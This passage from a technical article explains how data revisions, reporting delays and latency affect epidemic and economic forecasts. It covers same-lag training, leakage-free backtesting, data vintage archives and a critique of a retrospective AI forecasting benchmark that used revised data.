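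Hospital data give more direct evidence that errors in provisional data carry over into forecasts. In *Pancasting* (2020), Brooks corrected provisional influenza hospitalisation figures before forecasting. This removed almost all the bias in the first reports and, as a result, most of the bias in forecasts for the next week.

Regional comparisons are consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* (2019) cites earlier research in which larger revisions were associated with less accurate forecasts. The revisions may not have caused the inaccuracy, since a region with few reporting clinics could have both large revisions and an erratic series that would be difficult to forecast even from final data.

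### New Zealand's 2025 season

New Zealand began a winter forecasting programme in 2025. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's 15 reports, issued between 6 June and 3 October, and compares them with the data available at the end of the season.

The health service regularly raised its COVID-19 case count for the newest week in its next update. The effect on real-time estimates was greatest in late July, when they showed cases falling faster than they really were. To isolate the cause, the researchers refitted their trend model to the final data up to the date of each original report. They concluded that the low initial counts had biased the estimates downwards.

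For COVID-19 hospital admissions, by contrast, the estimated number in most reports was too high. Officials added late admissions but also reclassified some patients as not having been admitted because of COVID-19, and they often revised the same day's figure several times. A team that assumed provisional health data are always too low would have made the error worse.

The forecasts were still reasonably accurate. Their 95% intervals for the next 28 days contained 99.5% of daily case counts and 97.7% of daily COVID-19 admissions, so they were somewhat too wide. Influenza admissions had the worst average score for relative error, 0.45, against 0.39 for COVID-19 admissions and 0.25 for COVID-19 cases, even though the influenza data changed little after publication. The influenza data came from only four hospitals, and the low daily counts probably contributed more to the error than revisions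 did.

### Why the best coefficient changes

Correcting the newest value is one way to deal with provisional data. Another is to change how much weight the model gives it. Let x be the true value in this period and y the outcome in the next, both measured as differences from their averages:

y = 0.9x + e.

The true value has a variance of 4. The forecaster has only the first release, z = x + u, where u is noise with a variance of 1, unrelated to x and e. If the forecast is b × z, its error is

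y − bz = (0.9 − b)x − bu + e,

and the mean squared error is

4(0.9 − b)² + b² + Var(e).

The mean squared error is smallest when b = 0.9 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.72. The first two terms then add up to 0.648, compared with 0.81 when b = 0.9, so using the true coefficient on the noisy value raises the mean squared error by 0.162. The first release exaggerates how far x is from its average, and the smaller coefficient allows for that.

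A forecaster who downloads the latest vintage and fits a regression will still get a coefficient close to 0.9, because nearly all the rows in that vintage are old and heavily revised. Only the last few resemble the value that will go into the forecast. Clements and Galvão quote the economists Kishor and Koenig, who compare revised data to apples and new data to oranges, and write that the usual practice builds a cider press and then "feeds oranges into it, expecting somehow to get cider".

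When the revision is news, 0.9 remains right. In that case x = z + v, where v is unrelated to z, and

y = 0.9z + 0.9v + e.

The forecast is less accurate than it would be with the final value, because v is still unknown, but no other coefficient on z would improve it. This result applies to a model with one past value. Clements and Galvão show that with several past values, the coefficients estimated from final data are generally not the best ones for early releases, even when revisions are news.

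Late reporting in health data can require a larger coefficient. If the first release always contains 80% of the eventual count, a coefficient of 0.9 on the eventual count becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, on the first release. Real first releases are both incomplete and noisy, so a forecaster needs past releases to tell whether to raise or lower the coefficient.

Training on revised data also makes the prediction intervals too narrow. Suppose x and y are successive values of the same series, whose variance stays at 4. Then e has a variance of 0.76, and a model trained on final data bases its intervals on that variance. When the model receives a noisy first release, its mean squared error is 0.76 + 0.81 = 1.57. If the errors are normally distributed, its 95% intervals will contain the outcome only about 83% of the time.

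Clements and Galvão report that this kind of training makes prediction intervals for the next first release too narrow when revisions are noise and too wide when they are news. With news revisions, the training outcomes include later information that the next first release will not contain, so the model overestimates the variation. If the target is instead the final value, the intervals are too narrow with news revisions as well, because the training data don't reflect the uncertainty about the newest input.

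### Five ways to handle the newest values

A forecaster can drop the newest values, replace them with a nowcast, carry the nowcast's uncertainty into the forecast, model the revisions and future values together, or train the model on values as provisional as those it will receive. To get an idea of what each option can achieve, suppose in the same example that the first release is noisy but the previous period's value is already final.

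| What the forecast uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| First release × 0.9 | 1.57 |
| First release × 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Previous final value only | 1.38 |
| First release and previous final value, with the best weights | 1.11 |
| True current value (not available in practice) | 0.76 |

Dropping the first release altogether is slightly better here than giving it the right coefficient and using nothing else. Using both values is clearly best. A forecaster can do this in two steps, first combining the first release with what the previous value predicts, then multiplying the result by 0.9. The forecast comes to

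0.39 × first release + 0.46 × previous final value.

Given enough data, a regression trained on past first releases and the final values that preceded them would give the same two weights, as would a correctly specified joint model. In practice, the approaches differ because data are limited, reporting changes over time, and they treat uncertainty differently.

*Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) compared several remedies for reporting delays, using data on dengue in Puerto Rico and influenza-like illness in the United States, the two diseases used to test NobBS. The first weekly counts contained about 5% of the eventual dengue cases and roughly 70–90% of the eventual cases of influenza-like illness. The paper tested each remedy with two forecasting models, for the current week and for one and four weeks ahead.

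**Dropping recent values** requires no knowledge of the delays. Leaving out one to three weeks improved the coverage of the dengue intervals, with similar or smaller errors. For national influenza, it left errors the same or increased them. In simulations based on the dengue data, dropping values helped when the first report included less than about half of the eventual cases. That is a useful rule of thumb, but the threshold must also depend on how quickly the disease changes. If cases double every week, a forecast that ignores the last two weeks starts from a quarter of the current level.

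**Nowcasting first** keeps the information in the newest reports. The simplest version scales up each provisional count, much as the chain ladder does, and gives the results to an ordinary forecasting model. This improved coverage for both dengue and national influenza, and in most comparisons the errors were similar to or smaller than those from uncorrected data. But it was unstable for dengue because so few cases are reported early.

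A single corrected number also makes the forecast too confident. In the worked example, the best nowcast still has an error variance of 0.43. If the forecaster treats that nowcast as the truth, the 95% intervals will contain the outcome only about 90% of the time.

**Carrying the uncertainty forward** solves this by pooling many forecasts. The software draws sets of plausible final values for the recent weeks and runs the forecasting model on each set. Brooks and colleagues did this with a few thousand simulated histories, drawn from past revisions at the same lag. They gave more weight to revisions from a similar time of the season to allow for the change in the direction of the bias. Beesley and colleagues used only ten sets with one of their models. For dengue, pooling raised the coverage of 95% intervals from around 65% with simple rescaling to nearly 90%. The main drawback is computing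 time, since a slow model may have to run many times.

**Joint models** also use the epidemic's expected course to correct the data, as NobBS does by linking successive weeks. The evidence that this improves forecasts is mixed. Brooks found that a unified influenza model did better on some targets and worse on others than separate correction and forecasting steps. Clements and Galvão report that Kishor and Koenig's joint model forecast US output growth and inflation no more accurately than a single equation trained on data at the right lags. A joint model has more parameters to estimate, and they may change over time.

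Any correction can do harm when reporting patterns change. In one of Beesley and colleagues' simulations, the first report contained 5% of cases in past seasons but 50% in the current one. A forecaster using the old share would multiply the count by 20 instead of 2, a tenfold overestimate. Coverage fell to between 10% and 60%. When the share instead fell from 50% to 5%, the correction was far too small but still better than none, so it seems safer to correct too little than too much.

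In these simulations, estimating the reporting share from the last few weeks raised the coverage of one-week forecasts from below 20% to about 95%. The method compares early counts with the latest versions for the same weeks, so it needs no data from earlier seasons, but it corrects too little when the latest versions are still incomplete. Recent evidence matters because reporting can change between seasons, as it did substantially for influenza in some states. On the state influenza data, one of the two forecasting models did better on average with uncorrected data than with any correction.

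### Training on values at the same lag

The fifth remedy leaves the provisional values as they are and changes the training data. Each training example contains the inputs as they stood on a past forecast date. If the live model will receive a first release for last quarter and a second release for the quarter before that, every training example has the same combination.

The US GDP vintages that Clements and Galvão reproduce show the difference. Suppose a forecaster in early 2015 wants to predict GDP growth from its previous two values. The outcome in the newest training example is growth in the fourth quarter of 2014.

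| Training data | Input: second quarter | Input: third quarter | Outcome: fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lag | 1.12% | 0.87% | 0.65% |
| Latest vintage | 1.12% | 1.21% | 0.65% |

These quarterly growth rates are not annualised. The same-lag example uses 0.87% because that was the third-quarter figure available before the fourth-quarter estimate came out. The latest vintage has the revised figure, 1.21%, which a forecaster could not have used at the time. With same-lag examples, the regression learns to predict growth from first estimates and needs no separate model of the revisions.

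Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue for this approach and warn that training on the latest vintage can make even a useless predictor look valuable. Suppose the first release of an indicator contains no information about GDP, but the agency later revises both series using the same tax records. The revised series will move together, and the regression will give the indicator a coefficient that doesn't help in a live forecast.

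They tested several training methods on US GDP growth, using monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. The model forecast growth for each quarter from 1990 to 1997, before that quarter's first official estimate appeared. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, measured against GDP growth as published in January 1999.

| Training inputs | Training outcome | Error |
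|---|---|---|
| As they stood on each date | First release | 1.40 |
| First releases only | First release | 1.59 |
| As they stood on each date | Latest available | 1.62 |
| Latest available | Latest available | 1.71 |

The Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, had an error of 1.48. The model did worse than the consensus with conventional training and slightly better with same-lag training, though the exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 32 quarters. In a further test, the same-lag forecasts added information to the consensus at the 5% significance level, but the conventionally trained forecasts did not.

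Changing only the inputs reduced the error from 1.71 to 1.62. Using first releases as the outcome too lowered it to 1.40, even though the target was the revised figure. This works if revisions to the outcome are unpredictable, because they then act as noise in the training data, and removing them makes the coefficients more precise. The benefit should be greatest in small samples. For a model with one predictor, Koenig and colleagues calculate an expected reduction in error variance of 6.5% with 20 observations and 0.7% with 200.

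Their own check only partly supported that assumption. The monthly indicators did not predict GDP revisions (p = 0.45), but adding the first GDP release brought the result close to significance (p = 0.055). The assumption is much less plausible for epidemic counts. A model trained to predict first releases of hospital admissions would learn to forecast an undercount. Forecasters who need the final count should train on provisional inputs paired with final counts, even though they must then wait for the newest counts to become final.

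Clements and Galvão reach a similar conclusion about the inputs. They show that, with enough data and a stable revision process, same-lag training gives an autoregression the best coefficients for predicting the next first release, and intervals of the right width for that target. They expect the advantage over latest-vintage training to be larger when the sample is small, the series is persistent or the model includes other predictors. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* found that the choice of vintage mattered for deciding how many past values to include in a model, but made little difference to some other forecasting questions.

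Same-lag training shares the weakness of a fixed correction, because its coefficients reflect past reporting. If the noise in the worked example disappeared, a forecaster who kept using 0.72 would have a mean squared error 0.13 higher than with 0.9. The method also needs separate examples for each situation where the model will run. For example, a model that forecasts on Mondays and Thursdays may receive values at different lags on the two days. For influenza, a single coefficient for the whole season would average the early downward bias with the later upward one.

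### What the archive has to contain

Training on the latest vintage requires one download, whereas same-lag training requires a record of what was available on every past forecast date. Koenig and colleagues point out that this record can be short. Their model used five monthly changes in each of three indicators, so they needed a snapshot of 15 numbers for each of 72 quarters, or 1,080 numbers in all. They could find these in back issues of government publications. To backtest the conventional method, they needed complete histories from 33 vintages, which were harder to collect.

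For health data, old snapshots may not exist. The influenza series that Brooks and colleagues used has suitable final values from the 2003/04 season, but records of regional revisions begin only in late 2009. Training entirely on same-lag regional data would have excluded six usable seasons, not counting the 2009 pandemic. Avoiding this loss is a strong reason to nowcast first when seasons are few. In that two-step approach, the revision model can use the short archive while the forecasting model learns from the longer final series.

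New Zealand's forecasters had neither option in 2025, because they had only one version of the data from earlier seasons and no record of the numbers as first reported. Plank and colleagues suggest using the 15 updates saved during the season to estimate how likely each final count is, given the provisional count and its lag. One winter of updates may be enough to correct for the regular increase in the newest week's cases, but it provides little evidence for correcting hospital admissions, which officials were still revising months later.

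## Testing a model only on data it would have had

Forecasters can't test a model fairly without old versions of the data. A backtest runs a model on past dates and compares its forecasts with what happened, so it needs the data as they stood on those dates. Giving the model today's revised data causes information leakage, the use of data that did not exist on the forecast date.

### The backtest, step by step

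*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* sets out a detailed procedure, called VINTAGE-TS, for monthly economic data. So far it is only a protocol. Its author has run the software on simulated series and reports no results for real ones. The main steps would work in most fields:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the forecast dates, the horizons, the score and the version of the data that will count as the outcome.
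2. For the first forecast date, rebuild the vintage of that date.
3. Build training examples from that vintage and earlier ones. Keep an example only if its outcome was already available in the required version.
4. Choose the variables, settings and scaling from those examples alone, then fit the model.
5. Issue the forecast and store it unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other forecast date.
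7. Score all forecasts against the version named in step 1, using the same dates for every model.

For step 2, the archive needs two dates for each value, the first day v and the last day u on which it was current. A forecast dated o uses the value if

v ≤ o ≤ u.

Delphi's estimate of 3.32% for Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 was current from 9 to 11 May, so a forecast dated 10 May uses 3.32%. The software needs u, which marks when a value stopped being current, to look up the right value. But u must never be a predictor, because on 10 May nobody knew that a revision would arrive on the 12th.

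Step 3 matters most when the outcome is a mature value, such as the one in force L days after first publication. If r is the date of first publication, the example is usable only when

r + L ≤ o.

With L = 180, the model for a forecast dated 1 July 2025 can be trained on values first published by 2 January. A value first published on 10 January can be an input to that forecast, but it can't be used for training because its 180-day version doesn't exist yet.

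The VINTAGE-TS software includes a simple check that other forecasters could copy. The check changes every value published after the forecast date and runs the model again. If the forecast changes, the model has used some of those later values.

### Five routes for leakage

| Route | How later data get in | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Last week's admissions include patients whom hospitals reported after the forecast date | Use the vintage of the forecast date |
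| Training labels | The model learns from 180-day values that were only 60 days old | Wait until the required version exists |
| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation come from the whole series | Calculate them from data available on each date |
| Model selection | The researcher keeps the variables that worked best on revised data | Select again on each date, or use an earlier period |
| Pretrained weights | The model's original training data contained the later values | Check the training data, or forecast the future |

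Filling gaps in the data can also leak later information into a forecast. If April's value replaces a missing value for March, a forecast made in March uses information from April. VINTAGE-TS therefore allows only earlier values to fill gaps.

Later data can influence model selection, which is easier to overlook because the final run may use none of that data. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Tom Stark and Dean Croushore used the Akaike criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of coefficients, to choose how many past quarters of US output growth to include. The number ranged from one to five and sometimes differed between real-time and revised data. The Schwarz criterion, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily, was less sensitive to the data vintage.

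Some hindsight remains even when a model is tested on the correct vintage of data for every date. Stark and Croushore point out that people who develop a model already know how history turned out, and that little can be done about it. For example, a researcher who remembers the Omicron wave may design a model that copes with sudden waves.

Pretrained weights raise a similar problem, because a forecasting model downloaded today may have been trained on the revisions that a backtest is meant to exclude. VINTAGE-TS asks users to record the exact version of the weights, the training cutoff and any known overlap with the test series. If the overlap is unknown, the result is exploratory. Screening out known overlaps reduces the risk, but the surest test uses weights frozen before the outcomes exist. The same concern applies to a language model that writes forecasting code, since its training data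 may include the outcomes of past seasons.

Leakage doesn't always improve a score, so a poor result doesn't prove that a test was free of it. When a simple model in one VINTAGE-TS simulation used revised inputs instead of the original ones, its mean absolute error for the 180-day value fell from 0.748 to 0.671, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the first release, the error rose from 0.979 to 1.173. Errors in first releases persisted from month to month in this simulation, so correcting them removed information that helped to predict the next first release.

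### Where to find old vintages

The Philadelphia Fed's data set grew out of a dispute about whether models were being compared fairly with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of US economic forecasters. Modellers claimed to beat the survey, but they used data that had been revised many times since it was taken. Croushore and Stark (2001) describe in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* how they reconstructed the data the forecasters could have seen. Each quarterly vintage contains the data as they stood on the 15th of the quarter's middle month, close to the survey's deadline, with observations back to 1947.

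The work took years, and student interns did much of it, typing in figures from old publications. The numbers were often easier to find than the dates they became public, and the team included only observations that it knew were available at the time. To catch typing errors, it checked that the components of output added up to the total and plotted growth rates to look for odd values.

ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores the first and last date on which each value was current. Users have to request a historical period explicitly and check how far back the archive goes, because a series may have been added after many revisions, in which case its earliest archived value is not the first release. VINTAGE-TS recommends testing whether results change if each value becomes available one business day later, since archive dates may not match release dates exactly.

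Delphi's Epidata does the same for epidemic indicators. Bracher and Funk also mention EpiBenchmark, a new tool that saves dated copies of the outcomes so that others can reproduce the scores.

A list of individual records can sometimes replace missing snapshots. In *Retrospective evaluation of variant forecasting models*, a CDC report, Bakis, Magee and Olesen (2026) rebuilt past datasets of virus sequences by keeping only the sequences that laboratories had submitted by the forecast date. They warn against filtering by collection date instead, because a forecast dated 1 October would then include a sample collected on 20 September but not submitted until 15 October.

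This method can't recover records that somebody later deleted or corrected. It would also fail for a database such as ACLED's, which replaces an event's timestamp after every edit.

### What changes when economists switch vintages

Croushore and Stark tested how much the vintage matters, using a model that predicts US output growth from growth in the previous four quarters. They started with the November 1965 vintage, forecast average growth over the next four quarters, then moved forward one quarter and repeated this. They ran the test once with the vintage available at each date and once with the August 1999 vintage throughout. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. The forecast counts come from their later paper.

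| Version used as the outcome | Forecasts | Real-time data | August 1999 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 132 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| One year after the forecast period | 129 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last vintage before a major revision | 112 | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Revised data gave no advantage, which surprised Croushore and Stark. None of the differences between the two columns of errors was statistically significant. The choice of outcome made a larger difference, although the rows cover slightly different sets of quarters. One explanation they offer is that output growth is so hard to predict that the model's errors are much larger than the effect of the revisions.

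The differences between real-time and revised data are larger over shorter periods than in the long average. For forecasts one quarter ahead in 1970–74, the error was 4.39 with real-time data and 4.86 with revised data. In the second half of the decade, revised data gave slightly smaller errors. Forecasts for the fourth quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68% depending only on the data vintage, since all of them used the same quarters and the same method for choosing a model. Researchers often judge models on about five years of forecasts, which is short enough for such differences to determine which model appears most accurate.

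The result was clearer for inflation. The error one quarter ahead was 1.35 with revised data as both input and outcome, and 1.73 with real-time inputs and the last vintage before a major revision as the outcome. The error was also lower with revised data in every subperiod. Stark and Croushore attribute the difference between inflation and output mainly to persistence. Inflation depends more than output does on its value in the previous quarter, so a change to past values changes the forecast more.

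A fictional analyst, Frank Forecaster, illustrates the danger of testing a model on data it would not have had. Frank reads that an unspecified model had forecast errors of 4.85 for output growth and 1.90 for inflation between 1975 and 1979. He downloads the latest data, fits a simple model and gets errors of 4.36 and 1.53, apparent improvements of 10% and 19%. He later learns that the published forecasts came from the same model, run on the data available at the time.

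### Google's ERA and the CDC ensemble

*Nature* published a real case resembling Frank's in 2026. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint, describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the language model then rewrites the more promising versions. A tree search chooses which version to work on next, so the system can return to an earlier idea when the current one stops improving.

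In one test, ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, it searched for a model that did well over the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 25.9, which was 11% lower than the 29.1 of the CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble.

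The ensemble's forecasts were made during the season, but Aygün and colleagues produced ERA's retrospectively, using the data available on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. They called the test a "rigorous retrospective study", but they disclosed in their methods section that they had used these data and ignored possible differences from the data available on each forecast date.

Bracher and Funk suspected that the differences mattered, so they obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues and grouped them by how much the last value available to real-time forecasters later changed. A ratio below 1 favours ERA. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, in a holiday period when reporting is especially unreliable, accounted for 28% of ERA's total advantage.

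| Later revision of the last value | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble scored about the same where revisions barely changed the last value, but ERA scored 31% better where revisions changed it by more than a quarter. The nine of the 1,430 state-weeks with the largest revisions in numbers of admissions produced 20% of the total difference. In those nine, the average WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for ERA, because the ensemble relied on misleading real-time data while ERA had the corrected values.

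Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The table alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because ERA keeps a 7% advantage when the most heavily revised group is left out. But a revision of a few per cent can mean many admissions in a large state. In the roughly 60% of state-weeks where the last value changed by no more than 10 admissions, the advantage is only 2%. Leakage could also have helped when the last value hardly changed, since earlier values may have changed and ERA's models were also chosen using the May data. Rerunning ERA on the original vintages would show how much of the gain came from leakage, but Bracher and Funk did not do this.

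Aygün and colleagues argued in their supplement that the gains reflected "superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk quote this and disagree. They promise to link any reply in their manuscript, which does not yet include one.

The same problem affects some of ERA's other COVID-19 results. ERA wrote its own versions of eight models that teams had submitted to the hub, working from short descriptions, and six scored better than the originals. The originals had run on real-time data, so part of that improvement may also come from revised data. The claim that 14 of ERA's models beat the ensemble is based on only three weekly forecast dates in April 2025.

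*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's team then tested a changed system by submitting forecasts during the 2025/26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), for which there was little past data. The new version combined several machine-written models instead of selecting one. It consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it led the rankings for all three diseases.

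This is much stronger evidence for the method than the earlier test, because nobody could have used revisions that had not happened yet. But it doesn't show that the 11% figure was right. Bracher and Funk see no conflict between the two results, since the system had changed substantially and a model's relative performance can vary a good deal over time. They recommend that researchers compare a new method with a hub by submitting its forecasts to the hub in real time.

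A prospective trial takes a season, though, and teams may change their models while it runs, which makes it hard to tell which component helped. Bakis and colleagues argue that backtests remain useful for answering such questions and for testing models on difficult periods that the modeller chooses. In one test, they went back to 14 February 2022, when a new Omicron variant was spreading. A model that treated each state separately missed the variant's rise in Arizona, where data were fairly sparse, while a model that shared information between states predicted it.

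### Which version should count as the outcome?

The right outcome to score a forecast against depends on what the forecast is for. Croushore gives the example of Wall Street forecasters who try to predict the first release of GDP and so should be scored on that release. Someone trying to estimate the true size of the economy has more reason to use the latest figure. Other options are the value after a fixed time and the last vintage before a major revision.

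Judging a forecast against the latest figure can be unfair when the definition has changed since the forecast was made. In 1996 the US government began to calculate real output with regularly updated price weights instead of the prices of one base year. Forecasters had kept predicting the old measure until the switch, because nobody yet had official past data for the new one, so for some quarters the figure they were predicting was never published. Croushore and Stark show that average annual growth in business investment between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994 was 5.7% in the 1995 vintage but 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, largely because of the new method.

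The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub faces this problem continually. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes its first season, from October 2024 to June 2025. Each Wednesday, teams estimate what share of infections in each state belongs to each major clade, a branch of the virus's family tree. Their estimates cover every day from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it.

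Laboratories usually publish sequences weeks after someone collects the specimen, so there are rarely any data for the last week or two, and the few early sequences can mislead. On 19 February 2025, the early sequences from outside California suggested that clade 25A had jumped from below 25% to 50% in the latest available week, but later data showed a much more gradual rise.

The hub therefore waits until 90 days after the nowcast date, when nearly all the sequences have arrived, but classifies them with the family tree that existed on the nowcast date. In an example from Bakis and colleagues, scientists recognised two new clades, 24F and 24G, three days after a forecast date of 1 October 2024. A team could not have estimated the share of a clade that had no name yet, so sequences from the new clades count towards the older groups that the software would have assigned them to on 1 October.

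The hub's outcome includes late records but not later changes in definition. Economists do much the same when they score forecasts against the last vintage before a major revision. The approach would also suit Texas's test positivity, where a new dating rule and late results changed the same figures. It requires the agency to keep running its old method, or at least to keep the software.

Under the hub's fixed waiting period, specimens from the start of the window are 121 days old at scoring, while those from the end are only 80 days old. This difference should matter little here because nearly all sequences have arrived by then. With slower data, scoring each reference date after the same lag would be fairer.

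Partly reported days are also a problem, because a team could copy the share seen in the first few sequences, knowing that those sequences would be part of the final outcome. The main evaluation therefore leaves out any day for which a state already had sequences on the nowcast date. This removed 9.8% of the possible days, and including them did not change the overall findings.

Small samples also make estimates harder to judge. If a state eventually has three sequences for a day, a clade's observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, even if its true share is 20%. Once the final number of sequences is known, the hub simulates samples of that size from each team's estimates and compares them with the observed counts. Teams therefore only have to estimate the true shares, not how many specimens laboratories will sequence.

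Under these rules, a baseline that gave every state the same national estimate was hard to beat. Outside California, the best competing model was within about 1% of it. The hub produced the baseline's estimates for dates before 2 April 2025 retrospectively, but used only the data available on each date, so the baseline did not have the advantage that ERA had.

### When final data are good enough

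Testing on final data is safe when the series is hardly revised. Interest rates, for example, are never revised, and US consumer price figures are revised only for new seasonal factors or a new base year. For other series, a forecaster can compare a sample of first releases with their final values, checking the largest revisions as well as the average. In the ERA case, most state-weeks had revisions of 10% or less, but the rest accounted for much of the apparent gain.

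Growth rates are often safer than levels, because a revision that raises every value by the same percentage leaves growth unchanged. Croushore describes Philip Howrey's study of forecasts of US GNP between 1986 and 1991. Using real-time instead of revised data quadrupled the error variance for levels but changed it by only about 5% for growth rates. A large revision to a single quarter would still distort growth.

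Final data can also be acceptable when a study compares methods and gives every model the same data. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA's tree search with generating many programs and keeping the best. On an influenza forecasting task with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tree search had a WIS of 93, compared with 107 for the simpler method. Both methods had the same data, so revisions gave neither an obvious advantage. However, using the same data is not always enough, because final data can change which predictors look most useful.

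Final data are not an acceptable substitute for vintages when a model is compared with forecasts that other people made in real time. If no vintages survive, a cautious option is to withhold the most recent values from the model until they would have been close to final. For insurance claims that come within 5% of their final value after about 30 days, the backtest would leave out the last 30 days of inputs on every forecast date. The model would probably perform worse in this test than in practice, where it could make some use of the provisional values.

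## How latency decides which predictors can be used

On any forecast date, the series in a vintage end on different days. Hospital admissions may run to last Friday, wastewater samples to last Tuesday and internet searches to yesterday. A predictor that rises a week before admissions gives a forecaster no earlier warning if its values take a week longer to arrive.

### The time-advantage rule

Suppose a predictor has a lead of k days, so that its value for one day corresponds to the target k days later. The predictor's latency is a days and the target's is b days. On day T, the newest predictor value has the reference date T − a and corresponds to the target on day

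T − a + k.

The newest value of the target itself is for day T − b. The predictor therefore reaches further than the target's own history by

time advantage = (T − a + k) − (T − b) = k − a + b,

which is the lead, minus the predictor's latency, plus the target's latency. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Predictor and target | Lead (days) | Predictor's latency | Target's latency | Time advantage |
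|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater for hospital admissions | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Insurance claims for reported cases | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Internet searches for an official report | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The searches have no lead, but they give the largest advantage because the official report is so late. Wastewater has the longest lead, but most of that time has passed by the time its results come out.

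A hospital manager who wants warning before patients arrive should ignore the target's latency and subtract the predictor's latency from its lead. The result is one day for wastewater, zero for claims and minus one for searches. Yesterday's searches can't warn the manager about today, but they help a forecaster whose newest official figure is ten days old. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the manager's calculation in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, where they point out that a two-week lead shrinks to one week if the data take a week to appear.

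They also separate three claims that researchers often confuse. An "association" lead means that two series match best in hindsight when one is shifted in time. A "predictive" lead means that the indicator improves forecasts on data the model has not seen. An "operational" lead means that it still improves them after allowing for latency and revisions. Many published evaluations establish only an association lead.

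### Measuring the lead

The time-advantage rule requires a lead measured between reference dates. If researchers date the target by when it was reported, the measured lead already includes part of the target's delay, and adding the full delay would count that part twice.

In an early ten-week study, virus levels in sewage sludge ran 0 to 2 days ahead of positive tests by specimen date, but 6 to 8 days ahead by the date of the test result, according to Johns Hopkins' summary, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*. About six days of the longer lead came from slow testing. The same lead would be unlikely where tests are rapid or routine, according to the summary. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* likewise found that wastewater had no significant advantage over rapid tests in detecting new waves early.

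Published leads for wastewater vary widely. *Wastewater pandemic preparedness* cites leads of 2 to 14 days over case reports, with four days the most plausible figure, and 4 to 8 days over hospitalisations. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) cites an analysis of 189 treatment plants in which the lead over admissions ranged from 2 to 12 days, depending partly on the state. With the latencies in the first row of the table, a lead of 2 days gives a time advantage of −1 day and a lead of 12 days gives an advantage of 9 days, so a forecaster needs a local estimate of the lead.

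Estimates of how far one series leads another are often imprecise. The usual method shifts one series against the other and picks the shift with the highest correlation. In California and Massachusetts, COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions had correlations of roughly 0.75 or more at every shift up to a week in either direction, so the location of the maximum was weak evidence of the true lead. A maximum at the edge of the tested range is also suspect, because the correlation may peak outside that range or not at all.

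Smoothing can create or remove a predictor's lead over its target. A seven-day average ending today is centred three days ago, while a 21-day average is centred ten days ago. Smoothing the predictor over 21 days and the target over seven therefore delays the predictor by about a week relative to the target. Centred averages avoid this delay but use values from after the date they describe, which a forecaster would not have. Mellor and colleagues recommend smoothing both series in the same way, using only past values.

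### Weekly releases and slow revisions

When data come out once a week, their latency grows by a day each day until the next release. If the newest wastewater value is six days old on the day of release, it is 12 days old the day before the next one. With admissions published daily, the four-day advantage in the first example shrinks to −2 days over the same period and averages only one day. If admissions come out weekly on the same day as the wastewater results, the advantage stays at four days because both latencies grow together.

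The day of sampling matters for the same reason. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* reports a median wait for results of 26 to 37 hours for samples collected on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, but 74 hours for Friday samples, because the laboratory closed at weekends. Collecting the Friday sample on Thursday instead would have brought the result forward by nearly three days, although the sample would have been taken a day earlier.

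Waiting for revisions to settle adds to latency as well. If a forecaster uses a value only when it is w days old, w replaces a in the rule. Claims with a four-day lead look useful against cases that are one day late, but they take about 30 days to come close to their final values. A forecaster who waited that long would have a time advantage of

4 − 30 + 1 = −25 days.

Forecasters must therefore use provisional claims data or none at all. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* gives a median relative error of over 10% for the first reports, which is tolerable if the data arrive four weeks sooner.

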